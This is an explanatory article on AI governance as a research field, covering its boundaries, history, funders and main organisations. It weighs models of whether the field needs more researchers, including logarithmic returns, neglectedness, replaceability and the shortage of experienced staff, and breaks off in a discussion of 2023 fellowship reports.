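# AI governance as a research field: its size, its funding and the shortage of full-time researchers

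## What AI governance research is and who does it

AI governance research is the study of the rules, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Lawyers, political scientists, economists and computer scientists do it. They ask, for instance, whether developers of very large AI models should have to register them with a government, who should pay when an AI system causes harm, and how two rival states could check that each is keeping a promise to slow AI development. The field took its present shape after about 2016 and is still small compared with the industry it studies.

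People who fund or work in the field disagree about what its size implies. Some think each new researcher is very valuable because there are so few. Others think existing groups cannot use many more newcomers, or that advocates, founders and grantmakers (who find and assess projects for a funder) are scarcer than researchers. They all rely on counts of people and money, which depend on who qualifies as an AI governance researcher.

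### Where the research begins and ends

In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019), Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who founded one of the field's first groups, distinguishes two senses of "governance". The descriptive sense refers to the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. The normative sense refers to a good set of such processes, where "good" usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. Researchers study both, describing the rules that exist and arguing about which rules would be better.

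Rules about computing power are one example of what AI governance researchers study. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared American, European and Chinese rules with the technical tools then available and found that nobody had a method for verifying whether a developer was training a large model. One proposal they cite is to make chips that limit or report the number of computations they perform. Researchers at GovAI, a think tank, forecast how many models will cross various computing thresholds through 2028, a project that appears in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Regulators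 need such forecasts to know how many models a rule will cover.

Other work concerns standards, liability and international agreements. GovAI staff helped write a standard for how developers should report tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. Legal scholars ask how liability and antitrust law apply to AI developers. International relations scholars ask what verification and enforcement would stop states from racing to build advanced AI.

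The 10²⁵ threshold also illustrates how governance research differs from related work. The members of the European Parliament who voted for it were making policy, and a campaigner who lobbies them to lower it is an advocate. An AI company employee who adds up a model's training operations and notifies the Commission does compliance work, while an engineer who trains the model to refuse requests for weapon designs does technical safety research. A governance researcher answers questions about the rule, such as whether the threshold is right, whether anyone can check a model against it, and what happens if a dangerous model needs less computing than the threshold assumes. Dafoe (2018) makes the same distinction from technical safety in *AI Governance*, where safety research deals with the technical questions of how to build AI and governance research with the institutions and contexts in which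 people build and use it.

People often work across these boundaries. Markus Anderljung, who directs policy and research at GovAI, came very close to writing rules when he served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. A computer scientist who designs a chip that reports its own use could count as a governance researcher, a safety researcher or neither.

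### Catastrophic risk and the wider field

Most headcounts of the field cover only catastrophic-risk governance research, which concerns very large harms from advanced AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives a typical list of these harms: people losing control of powerful AI systems, malicious groups misusing them, war between great powers, and authoritarian rule that nobody can dislodge.

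The wider field includes work in law, ethics, public administration and political science on any effect of AI. For example, the AI Act requires that the data used to develop high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, have suitable statistical properties, with attention to bias. Reuel and colleagues point out that there is no agreed definition of fairness on which to base a check of this requirement. A scholar working on that problem is doing AI governance research in any ordinary sense, but will be missing from most counts of the field.

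Funders also separate work on catastrophic risks from other AI governance work. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, invited applications in six areas: technical governance, government policy, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Its *Request for Proposals* excluded governance work without likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks. In Britain, the responsible minister told Parliament that the AI Security Institute, a state research body, deals with serious risks such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks, while other parts of the same department handle bias and discrimination.

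Dafoe explained that the 2018 agenda concentrated on extreme risks because they are often more urgent to anticipate and markets are less likely to deal with them. Another reason was that the intended readers already cared about extreme stakes, many of them through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Dafoe added that this focus did not necessarily mean that extreme outcomes were likely or were the most important risks.

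Some organisations study both catastrophic risk and other AI governance questions, which makes it hard to count the researchers in each area. In 2025 GovAI published a model of how AI might raise the risk of bioterrorism. It also published a comparison of data-centre costs in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and its researchers took part in a randomised trial of AI tools for legal work. Counting by employer rather than by project would class everyone behind these studies as working on catastrophic risk. Matthijs Maas's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* describes a community that has become established but whose research programmes are still unclear to both members and outsiders. His separate review, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, covers the field's vocabulary, including what "policy" and "governance" mean.

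### How the field began

Dafoe founded GovAI at Yale University in 2016. In 2018 it became an academic centre at Oxford, within the Future of Humanity Institute, whose scholars had long studied the possibility of machines more capable than people. Dafoe said that year that GovAI had "almost a dozen" people, in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (*Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*). Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute funded the centre. GovAI (2018) described the whole field as "in its infancy". GovAI left the university in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit, although it counts 2025 as its first full year of independence.

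Dafoe's research agenda, published in August 2018, introduced newcomers to the field. It has three parts, which Dafoe compared to the work of building a city. The first is the technical landscape, which covers what AI systems will be able to do, when, and how safely, and corresponds to knowing the price and strength of steel. The second is the politics of firms, governments and publics, including the danger of an international race, and corresponds to understanding the quarrels between developers, residents and businesses. The third, which Dafoe called ideal governance, covers the institutions people would build if they could cooperate, and corresponds to drawing the city's master plan. Dafoe warned that getting up to speed could take several months, whereas newcomers to mature fields need years to find a way to contribute.

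The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) followed in January 2019, on a much larger scale. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a grant of $55 million over five years to start a think tank in Washington that would advise policymakers on security and new technology, beginning with AI. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the American intelligence services. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that useful advice might be impossible so early, that attention from a new centre might lead to premature regulation, and that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Matheny left for the White House in 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave another $38.9 million that August. By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff, and its funding for 2019 to 2025 came to over $100 million.

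Demand for AI governance research grew after 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year, and governments began to legislate more actively. Reuel and colleagues cite a count of AI-related laws that rose from one in 2016 to 28 in 2023. In November 2023 the British government held a summit on advanced AI at Bletchley Park and announced an AI Safety Institute, which it later renamed the AI Security Institute. The United States and Japan also set up institutes. Until then, most people who studied the risks of advanced AI full-time had worked for charities, universities or AI companies.

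### Who employs the researchers

Independent think tanks are funded by grants and donations and answer to their own boards. GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff and spent $11.9 million that year, about three-fifths of it on people. Its named funders are Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, and it also has smaller donors. Its staff write reports and papers, advise governments and AI companies on request, and run a fellowship, a paid and supervised three-month placement for people entering the field. GovAI hopes to expand its American policy team from five people to dozens (GovAI, 2026). No minister or chief executive can tell GovAI what to publish, but it has a reason to keep the confidence of its few large funders.

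CSET is a centre within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Its staff must follow the university's rules on financial conflicts of interest and disclose outside interests to their managers. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists one donor above $10 million, Open Philanthropy, and many smaller ones, including Google.org, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia. The centre produces reports, public data tools, briefings and testimony to Congress. For one report, its researchers reviewed nearly 3,000 contract awards to see which firms supply AI to the Chinese military (CSET 2026). CSET does not lobby or advocate policies, though its publications may include a researcher's view of which actions would promote security.

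CSET and GovAI are legally separate but closely connected. Helen Toner, CSET's interim executive director, sits on GovAI's board and was once a GovAI research affiliate. Before that, she worked for Open Philanthropy, which has funded both organizations.

The AI Security Institute, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has the largest budget among these examples. It answers to ministers and through them to Parliament. Taxpayers provide £66 million a year, and HM Treasury promised a further £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). More than 100 technical staff test AI models before and after their release, study how well safeguards hold up, and report to policymakers. The institute also gives grants to outside researchers. Much of this is technical safety research by Dafoe's definition, even though a government does it in order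 to govern. Counting these staff as governance researchers can add a hundred people or more to an estimate of the field's size.

AI companies also employ governance researchers. Dafoe, for example, is Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Companies fund these teams themselves, and the teams report to company executives. They typically write safety frameworks, documents that set thresholds beyond which a model would pose unacceptable risk and state what the company will do to stay below them. Researchers inside a company can learn about models that outsiders have never seen, but they also study rules that would constrain their employer, which has a say in what they publish.

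Advocacy groups want a particular outcome, and some do research to support it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, campaigns for an international halt to the development of AI that surpasses people. Private donors and foundations fund it, and it answers to its board. Barnett and Scher work on its technical governance team, and their agenda lists open research questions much as Dafoe's did. It also opens with the view that the default course of AI development will probably end in catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. CSET writes in a very different style, but the agenda's questions are real research questions, and a headcount that excluded everyone at advocacy groups would miss the people working on them.

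### Part-time work and the full-time equivalent

A good part of the field's work comes from people who have another job. A law professor who mainly teaches contract law may write one paper a year on AI liability. CSET's founding team included Jamie Baker, who was also a professor at Syracuse University and the director of an institute there. Think tanks also list affiliates, who contribute their name and some of their time but are paid elsewhere. Dafoe works full-time at Google DeepMind and is also an affiliate of GovAI and a visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, so adding up staff pages without removing duplicates would count him three times.

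Fellows usually work full-time, but only for a few months, while civil servants often follow AI all year as one subject among several. There is some exchange between the two groups. GovAI has lent staff, part-time or full-time, to Britain's science ministry and to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It also runs a part-time course for people in policy jobs in Washington.

Full-time equivalents (FTE) measure all these people's work on one scale. One FTE is one person's full working time for a year, so each person counts as the share of the week they work on the subject multiplied by the share of the year. A think-tank researcher who works on it full-time all year counts as 1, a professor who gives it one day a week as 0.2, a fellow on a three-month full-time placement as 0.25, and an affiliate who comes to the occasional seminar as roughly 0. The headcount for this group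 is four, but the total is 1.45 FTE.

The gap between headcount and full-time equivalents (FTE) is just as wide with real numbers. GovAI's annual report lists 74 fellows for 2025 in one place and 81 in another. At three months each, they come to between 18 and 20 FTE over the year. Even that figure overstates their research capacity in one respect, because FTE measures time, not skill. Three months of a beginner's time and three months of a director's both count as 0.25.

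### Neglectedness, marginal value and absorptive capacity

The argument about whether the field needs more people relies mostly on three further terms. One is neglectedness, which means how few people and resources a problem receives relative to its importance. Because it is a ratio, a headcount alone cannot establish it. Fifty researchers might be plenty for a minor problem but far too few for a grave one. Dafoe advised researchers to choose questions that are important, tractable and neglected, and gave two signs of neglect: the answer does not directly and exclusively add to anyone's profit or power, and the question falls outside the usual interests of established research communities. How neglected AI governance looks depends on which of the field boundaries described above is used. Someone who counts only catastrophic-risk researchers will find it far more neglected than someone who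 also counts every law professor with a paper on algorithmic bias.

Marginal value is what one more person or dollar adds, given those already there. If V(n) is the value of n researchers' work, the marginal value of the next researcher is V(n + 1) − V(n). This can differ greatly from the average value, V(n)/n. Ten researchers may do excellent work while an eleventh adds little, because the best questions are already taken or nobody has time to supervise. The eleventh may also add more than the average by bringing a skill that the other ten lack.

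Estimating marginal value also requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise. If a think tank has one vacancy and two almost equally good applicants, the one who is hired adds only the small difference between them, whereas a donor who pays for a second post adds a full researcher's work.

Absorptive capacity is how many new people, or how much new money, existing groups can put to good use in a given period. For example, GovAI enlarged its operations staff (the people who recruit, run the office and handle contracts) during 2025. It expects the larger team to let it hire up to 30 more staff over the coming years and support more than 100 fellows. Without the recruiters and office managers, the same funding for researchers would have produced less work.

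The term "absorptive capacity" comes from the study of firms. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced it in 1990 to describe a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, so a company that does its own research is better placed to learn from other people's. In the debate about AI governance, the term refers instead to the field's ability to take in people and money, which is usually limited by the number of supervisors, managers and posts. Cohen and Levinthal's findings about firms are therefore not evidence that think tanks have no room for more staff or funding.

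## The view that a small field makes each new researcher valuable

The usual case for more AI governance researchers starts from how few people work on the subject. That leaves many important questions with nobody working on them, and a newcomer can take one of the best. Dafoe argued for investing in the field in a September 2020 essay, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*. He called the field new and "relatively neglected" and predicted that AI governance would become one of the most important global issues. GovAI had nine core researchers that year.

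80,000 Hours took a similar view in its 2021 career guide, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*. It estimated that 20 to 50 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, but only a handful worked on strategy or policy with a long-term perspective. It argued that the field was therefore small enough for top researchers to make an especially big contribution by founding parts of it. More recently, in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours estimated that only a few thousand people were focused on the most important challenges of every kind from AI.

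Part of this argument is about diminishing returns, which can be tested with simple mathematics. The rest is about the influence that early researchers gain over a field, which is harder to measure.

### Why returns diminish

In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns", under which each doubling of resources in an area with many different problems tends to produce the same benefit as the last.

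To see why, suppose a field has thirty equally valuable questions. Ten take a month each, ten take ten months and ten take a hundred months. If researchers start with the easy ones, they finish the first ten after 10 months of work, the next ten after 110 months and the last ten after 1,110 months. Each batch brings the same benefit but takes ten times as much work as the one before. Cotton-Barratt derives the law from assumptions like these. The questions must vary widely and fairly evenly in difficulty, harder ones must not be systematically more valuable, and no single answer can be far more valuable than all the others.

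That last assumption is strong for AI governance. If one workable way of verifying a treaty mattered more than everything else the field produced, returns would jump when somebody found it. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating such a case as a single problem of unknown difficulty. The expected benefit is then still roughly logarithmic, although the actual benefit arrives all at once.

Researchers also don't know in advance which questions are easy, so Cotton-Barratt modelled people who divide their effort equally among all the open questions. With 100 questions, each 5% harder than the one before, doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, compared with the factor of 2 implied by the logarithmic rule. With 200 questions, the factor was 1.9. The decline was slower with 100 questions because the researchers were running out of questions. Cotton-Barratt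 thought this unusual, since work in a field generally opens up more questions than it closes.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had accumulated at a steady rate while the resources spent on science grew exponentially, which is the pattern logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States followed a similar pattern. Cotton-Barratt expected logarithmic returns in areas such as lobbying for a set of related policy changes too, but discoveries are much harder to define there.

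### What one more researcher adds

Let N be the number of full-time equivalents in the field and let the total value of their work be V(N) = k·ln(N). The constant k sets the scale. It is the value the field gains whenever its workforce grows by a factor of about 2.72, so a doubling is worth 0.69k. One more person adds

V(N + 1) − V(N) = k·ln(1 + 1/N) ≈ k/N.

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives about 100 full-time equivalents in non-technical AI safety work, including advocacy, in 2022 and 489 in 2025. If each doubling of the field does the same amount of good, adding 100 people in 2022 would have done as much good as adding 489 in 2025. Growth alone would therefore have cut the value of one more person by roughly four-fifths.

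The four-fifths figure still holds if both counts are too low by the same factor, but the true fall was smaller if the later count was more thorough. The example also uses the workforce in a given year as N, whereas Cotton-Barratt's curve depends on all the work done so far. Suppose the field had done 200 person-years of work by 2022 and then grew steadily to 489 people. It would have added about 880 person-years by 2025, making the total more than five times as large. Had it started with 400 person-years, the total would have roughly tripled. The value of an entrant's work would have fallen by about 80% in the first case and 70% in the second.

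The choice of curve matters more. A common alternative makes the marginal value proportional to N^(−η), where returns diminish faster as η rises and η = 1 gives the logarithmic case. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, derives this curve from the supply of opportunities. Suppose people always take the best remaining opportunity, and the amount of work with a cost-effectiveness of at least x is proportional to x^(−α). Then η = 1/α. If mediocre opportunities greatly outnumber excellent ones, α is high and returns fall slowly. In the comments, Cotton-Barratt still leaned towards the logarithmic model for research breakthroughs but allowed that the alternative might suit research funding, because a funder can find plenty of mediocre research to pay for.

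According to the same post, Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but it used η = 0.375 for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. There is also some evidence specific to young fields. In Roland Wagner-Döbler's work, which Cotton-Barratt cites, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones, which corresponds to η = 0.5.

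| Returns curve | Value of an entrant at 489 FTEs, compared with 100 FTEs | Rise in k that would cancel the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 20% | 4.9 times |
| Square root (η = 0.5) | 45% | 2.2 times |
| Open Philanthropy's figure for GiveWell (η = 0.375) | 55% | 1.8 times |

A new researcher's value falls by about half or more on each of these curves. Someone who thought AI governance research was an excellent career in 2022 because so few people did it should have found that argument much weaker by 2025, unless something else had changed.

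### If the problem became more important

The value of k may well have changed too, since it depends on how much is at stake and on how far research can affect the outcome. The field was nearly five times as large in 2025 as in 2022. Under the logarithmic model, if k doubled over that period, an entrant in 2025 was worth about 40% as much as one in 2022. If k rose fivefold, the two were worth about the same, and if it rose tenfold, the later entrant was worth twice as much.

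There are good reasons to think k rose. In 2022 few governments were asking how to regulate general-purpose models, and by 2025 the European Union had a law regulating them. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy above technical safety research in its career ranking. It explained in *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* that governments were readier to act than a few years earlier, that industry had begun to push back against rules, and that even a technical breakthrough would probably need good policy to ensure that companies applied it. It added that work on AI governance had once largely meant researching "nascent ideas", whereas by 2024 people were debating liability rules, security standards and other specific policies.

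Neglectedness cannot explain much of that change in ranking. McAleese counted about 300 FTEs in technical safety for 2022 and 620 for 2025. If governance and technical safety had the same k, a new governance researcher would have been worth three times as much as a new technical one in 2022, but about 1.3 times as much in 2025. 80,000 Hours still listed governance's less developed state among its reasons, but by then the case for ranking it first had to rely mainly on k.

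*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns do not guarantee that one more person helps more in a smaller field. Suppose an entrant's contribution is k divided by the number of people in the field, where k reflects how tractable the problem is. A field with 500 people and k = 10 then gains 0.02 from an entrant, while a field with 100 people and k = 1 gains only 0.01. Neglectedness remains a useful guide if k varies less between problems than headcount does. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defends a similar claim, estimating that the share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve usually varies by a factor of 100 to 1,000, whereas the scale 80,000 Hours uses for neglectedness covers a factor of a million. But that range is for comparing very different problems, so it doesn't help much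 with a single field over three years, where a fivefold change in k is enough to reverse the conclusion.

k can also fall. 80,000 Hours notes in *AI policy in the US government* that opportunities to influence policy can open and close quickly. Once legislators have settled a rule, research on what it should contain is worth less until they reopen it.

### What early researchers do besides write papers

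Dafoe's essay makes a different argument for entering early. Research produces assets that people draw on when they later make important decisions, among them chief executives, generals and heads of state. The product model, as Dafoe calls it, counts only the written answers, as one might when funding vaccine research. Dafoe's field-building model also counts researchers' growing competence, their authority and contacts, and the newcomers they train and place in jobs. Dafoe guessed that written answers account for only about 20% of the value of AI governance research and these other assets for the rest.

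The main illustration is nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. Nobody could have written a usable plan for international control at that point. When governments attempted it in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on relations with the Soviet Union, technical details of the bomb and the personalities of a few officials. The most serious American plan needed scientists such as Robert Oppenheimer who could adapt what they knew to the negotiation. Dafoe concludes that AI governance needs experts who are ready when the decisions come and whom the decision-makers trust. The example is better evidence that experts are needed than that they can change the outcome, since the attempt at international control failed even with Oppenheimer involved.

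In a more recent case, CSET's staff began studying export controls on AI hardware in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*. They had answers ready when the American government wanted them. CSET researchers testified to Congress, and Matheny's job at the White House was to advise the president on technology and national security. Individual careers could also move quickly. Ben Garfinkel graduated in 2016, became a researcher at GovAI and was its acting director by the end of 2021. A careers organisation picked these success stories to encourage readers, so they show what early entry can lead to but not how often it does.

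Early researchers also define the questions, and those who do it well shape what dozens of later researchers study. The 2021 guide said that nobody had yet stated the key questions clearly, so the field needed "disentanglement research", which breaks a vague worry into problems that other people can work on.

A large field can still have neglected topics. Suppose a field has 20 equally important topics, of which 19 have 24 researchers each and one has only four. If returns are logarithmic within each topic, the next researcher adds six times as much to the smallest topic as to any other. Using k/N for the whole field therefore understates what a newcomer can add by choosing a neglected topic and overstates what they add to a popular one.

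If an early researcher also brings in m other people who would not otherwise have come, the contribution is closer to (1 + m)k/N. This is the strongest reason to think the simple formula undervalued the people who joined before 2022. It is a weaker reason to join now, because fellowships already recruit newcomers and many of the people a researcher encourages would have found the field anyway. Dafoe also expected the balance to shift, and wrote in the notes to the essay that the product model becomes more appropriate as problems come into focus, grow urgent and "demand a written solution". For example, a regulator who must set a computing threshold this year needs the answer more than they need a well-connected community of people who have thought about thresholds.

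### Whether teams need a minimum size

The value of each additional researcher may rise before it falls. *Against neglectedness* argues that neglectedness is a poor guide where work does little good until somebody combines it all. Verifying an agreement to limit AI training could be such a case. It might need an engineer to design the monitoring, a lawyer to draft the inspection rules and a diplomat who knows what the other side would accept. If all three parts are necessary, the work has no value until the third specialist joins, but the formula k/N gives that specialist the least value.

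The logarithmic model is wrong for the first people in a field because ln(0) is minus infinity, which makes the first researcher infinitely valuable. Cotton-Barratt accepts that the approximation fails at this stage, but he suspects that early returns may be higher than logarithmic.

The best reply is that the minimum applies to a team or a topic, and that the field as a whole passed it years ago. GovAI's nine core researchers and their collaborators published two major reports and 15 academic papers in 2020. The first two specialists in the example also deserve some credit if they could reasonably expect a third to join, because without them the third would have achieved nothing. However, the minimum does weaken the advice to fill empty topics, because a lone newcomer to an empty topic may achieve less than someone who joins two people already working on another.

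### Whether a few people do most of the valuable work

Averages can mislead if a small number of researchers produce nearly everything of value. According to the 2021 guide, almost everyone who entered the field as a researcher had until recently quickly become one of its top 30 or so people. Several experts have warned 80,000 Hours that much AI governance research may prove useless.

If Wagner-Döbler's square-root pattern held exactly, so that the number of first-rate contributors equalled the square root of the total, a field of 100 researchers would have 10 of them and a field of 489 would have 22. The chance that one more entrant adds a first-rate contributor would be about 1 in 20 at the smaller size and 1 in 44 at the larger. These figures are only illustrative, and Cotton-Barratt questions how well a count of first-rate contributors measures a field's progress.

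Defenders of the neglectedness argument can accept all this. Nobody can reliably identify the best researchers before they have done any research, so the field has to try many people to find a few. Dafoe counts this screening, along with training, among the main benefits of funding research. Less original researchers can also save the best ones time by checking data or handling legal questions. The average value of an entrant could therefore still be k/N.

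But a person deciding on a career should consider how much entrants vary, as well as the average. If one entrant in twenty produces almost all the value, the typical entrant adds close to nothing, and someone with good evidence of unusual ability can expect to add many times k/N. 80,000 Hours advises people to test themselves by writing about AI policy and asking for feedback. If they have made little progress after about a month, it advises against spending much more time working alone.

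### Whether early work can do harm

In the logarithmic model, every additional person makes things better, which is too optimistic. 80,000 Hours said in 2021 that it was easy to make things worse by accident. Its 2023 guide, *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, added that advocacy can polarise public opinion or provoke a backlash. In its current guide to American government work, it also warns against giving the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is, and against suppressing technology that would have been very beneficial.

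Suppose an entrant has a 1% chance of causing damage worth 0.2k, for an expected harm of 0.002k. In a field of 100, that leaves most of the 0.010k benefit, but in a field of 489 it cancels almost all of the benefit. The expected harm probably falls as the field grows, because a larger field may be better at catching mistakes and one person's error may do less damage there. But unless the harm falls at least as fast as the benefit, the objection gets stronger as the field grows.

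80,000 Hours points out that a misguided think tank report is much easier to correct than a harmful government policy. It also advised newcomers in 2021 to spend their first few years learning about the issues and meeting people before pushing any specific proposal. Easier correction and time spent learning both reduce the risk from an ordinary bad paper. They help less when someone influential chooses a bad question, which can misdirect other researchers for years. This risk is greatest with the early entrants who have the most power to shape the field, for better or worse.

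### Whether someone else would have taken the job

The formula k/N also applies only if a new researcher makes the field one person larger. A new hire does not do this if the organisation had one vacancy and would have filled it anyway. 80,000 Hours popularised this point, known as replaceability, with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If another surgeon would have taken the job and performed most of them, the first surgeon saves far fewer than 100 additional lives.

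It later decided that people were taking the idea too far. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it apologised for possibly having discouraged people from taking valuable jobs. If the person hired had turned the job down, the employer might have found nobody suitable or had to hire someone much worse. When that person takes the job, the next candidate is also free to do something else useful.

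These replies affect estimates of how much a new researcher adds. Suppose the successful applicant's work is worth 1 and the runner-up's 0.9, and there is a 20% chance that the post would otherwise have stayed empty. By hiring the better applicant, the employer gains 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 on average. If the runner-up would certainly have been hired instead, the gain is only 0.1.

How much a new researcher adds to the field can depend heavily on what the runner-up does next. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes a software developer who loses a job at one charity and takes a post at a second, displacing a weaker developer who moves to a third. Each organisation ends up with somebody slightly better. If the chain ends at a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field has gained a person. In the calculation above, the total gain returns to 1 if the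 runner-up takes such a post and does equally good work there. If every post would have been filled anyway, the chain ends with somebody leaving the field, and the gain is only the difference between that person's work and the newcomer's.

*Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that a candidate displaced by a newcomer may still do good elsewhere, but perhaps for a cause the newcomer cares about less. A newcomer who displaces a candidate into clean-energy research has partly contributed to clean energy.

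So the neglectedness argument applies in full to a researcher who brings new funding, starts an organisation or fills a post that would have stayed vacant. It applies only weakly to one of several good applicants for a fixed number of jobs, because an organisation that turns away strong candidates every year gains very little from one more.

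## The view that experienced people and posts are scarce, not newcomers

In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (September 2017), Carrick Flynn expected that most people who wanted to help, even extremely talented ones, would struggle to contribute directly in the near term, although the field had few researchers. Flynn had handled recruitment at the Future of Humanity Institute for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme. He thought that most of the important questions were too poorly defined for an ordinary researcher to work on, and that the organisations had too few managers and administrators to take people in. The institute alone had four operations jobs to fill within months.

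He did not want them to give up. He thought the field might one day need many people at short notice, so he advised most readers to prepare by studying subjects such as law or economics and taking influential jobs, especially in the American government. But he wanted to hear at once from people with a record of clarifying vague questions, specialists in areas such as Chinese politics and international law, and experienced managers.

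Flynn has since marked the post as no longer endorsed, but others have kept making versions of its argument. If nobody can give newcomers a workable question, supervise their work and hire them afterwards, the field's small size is a poor guide to how much one more person would add.

### Disentanglement research

Flynn thought the scarcest skill was making vague questions workable in a subject whose basic concepts and methods nobody has settled. He coined the term "disentanglement research" for this, which 80,000 Hours later borrowed. His main example of someone good at it was Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute.

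Ben Garfinkel, later of GovAI, gave an example of a question that needs this treatment: what might the arrival of advanced AI look like, and how would the policy implications differ? AI might improve steadily and piecemeal, as industrial technology did during the industrial revolution, or it might jump suddenly from roughly present-day systems to ones that outperform people at nearly everything. Writers who had argued about this for years had trouble explaining their views to one another because the terms were so vague. Garfinkel thought a good list of scenarios would let people say that a policy helps in scenarios A and B but not in C.

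Suppose the policy is a rule for models above some threshold of computing power. If AI improves steadily, regulators will have time to revise the threshold, and an economist could study how often they should. If a sudden jump is possible, an engineer could study whether a dangerous model might fall below the threshold. A competent specialist can work on either question without first having a theory of how AI will develop.

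Until somebody has done that early work, an employer with money will still find it hard to hire, because a manager cannot divide a vague question among five people or write a sensible job description for it. Flynn thought good disentanglement was easy to recognise once finished, but that the only reliable predictor of who could do it was a record of having done it before, which newcomers lack. He also expected a single success to create work for dozens or hundreds of other people, so his argument is consistent with a few early researchers being extremely valuable.

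Some readers doubted that clearer concepts were what the field lacked. One commenter with experience of medicine argued that ten clever outsiders theorising about the medical establishment would produce nonsense that a veteran could refute in minutes. AI strategy depends on governments and companies, so by this argument the field needed people who had worked inside them. Flynn's reviewers disagreed about how many concrete questions were already available.

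Flynn thought governments could safely act on only three or four recommendations, among them funding safety research and avoiding an arms race, and that most other proposals should wait until the strategy was clear. Another commenter replied that governments would make AI policy anyway, and that people who held back would lose influence over it. The European Union later passed its AI Act without waiting for researchers to agree on a strategy.

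### Why money did not solve the problem

Vague questions also made it hard to give money away. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser, who led that grantmaking, explained that it was difficult to know which "intermediate goals" to fund. An intermediate goal is a change, such as a new law, that would make good outcomes from advanced AI more likely. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it might also increase that risk by favouring development in countries with lower safety standards.

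Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty" and showed its cost with an example. A grant of $1 million has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. A second grant has the same 40% chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected benefit is

0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units,

at $50,000 each. The second grant is as likely to succeed as the first but only half as good, which may put it below the funder's minimum. Open Philanthropy's list of grants made at least partly for AI governance ran to 37 in about five years. Many went to research on which goals were worth pursuing, or to training people who might pursue them later.

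A year later, Muehlhauser wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants to spend money as quickly as it wanted. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little agreement, even on whether slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely. He also found it hard to define projects for researchers who did not share his concern with the very long-term future.

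His other complaint was that there were too few suitable people. He guessed that a few thousand people worldwide prioritized the long-term future, and that far fewer had the skills and interest to work on AI governance. He supports only part of Flynn's case, because he describes a shortage of people in general and one of his remedies was to recruit more of them.

His advice to would-be strategy researchers is closer to Flynn's. He says they should study many subjects, talk at length with veterans, and work in a government or a leading AI company, ideally both. Failing that, they could answer a narrow question already chosen by someone with that background. Either option would take some of the veterans' time.

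Muehlhauser had difficulty finding grants partly because Open Philanthropy funded only projects above a minimum expected benefit per dollar. A funder with a lower minimum could have paid for more researchers, though each might have achieved less.

### What employers and trainers reported in 2023

In *AI strategy career pipeline*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) pointed out that three organisations had no summer research programme that year and that there were as few job openings as ever. People who ran training programmes replied in the comments and described different problems.

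Garfinkel wrote that GovAI accepted something like 5% of applicants to its summer fellowship and was rejecting people who seemed "really promising". Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, said it had cancelled its own fellowship because it lacked staff capacity and money, especially after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor. Wildeford thought the bigger problem was the shortage of permanent jobs for people who had finished a fellowship.

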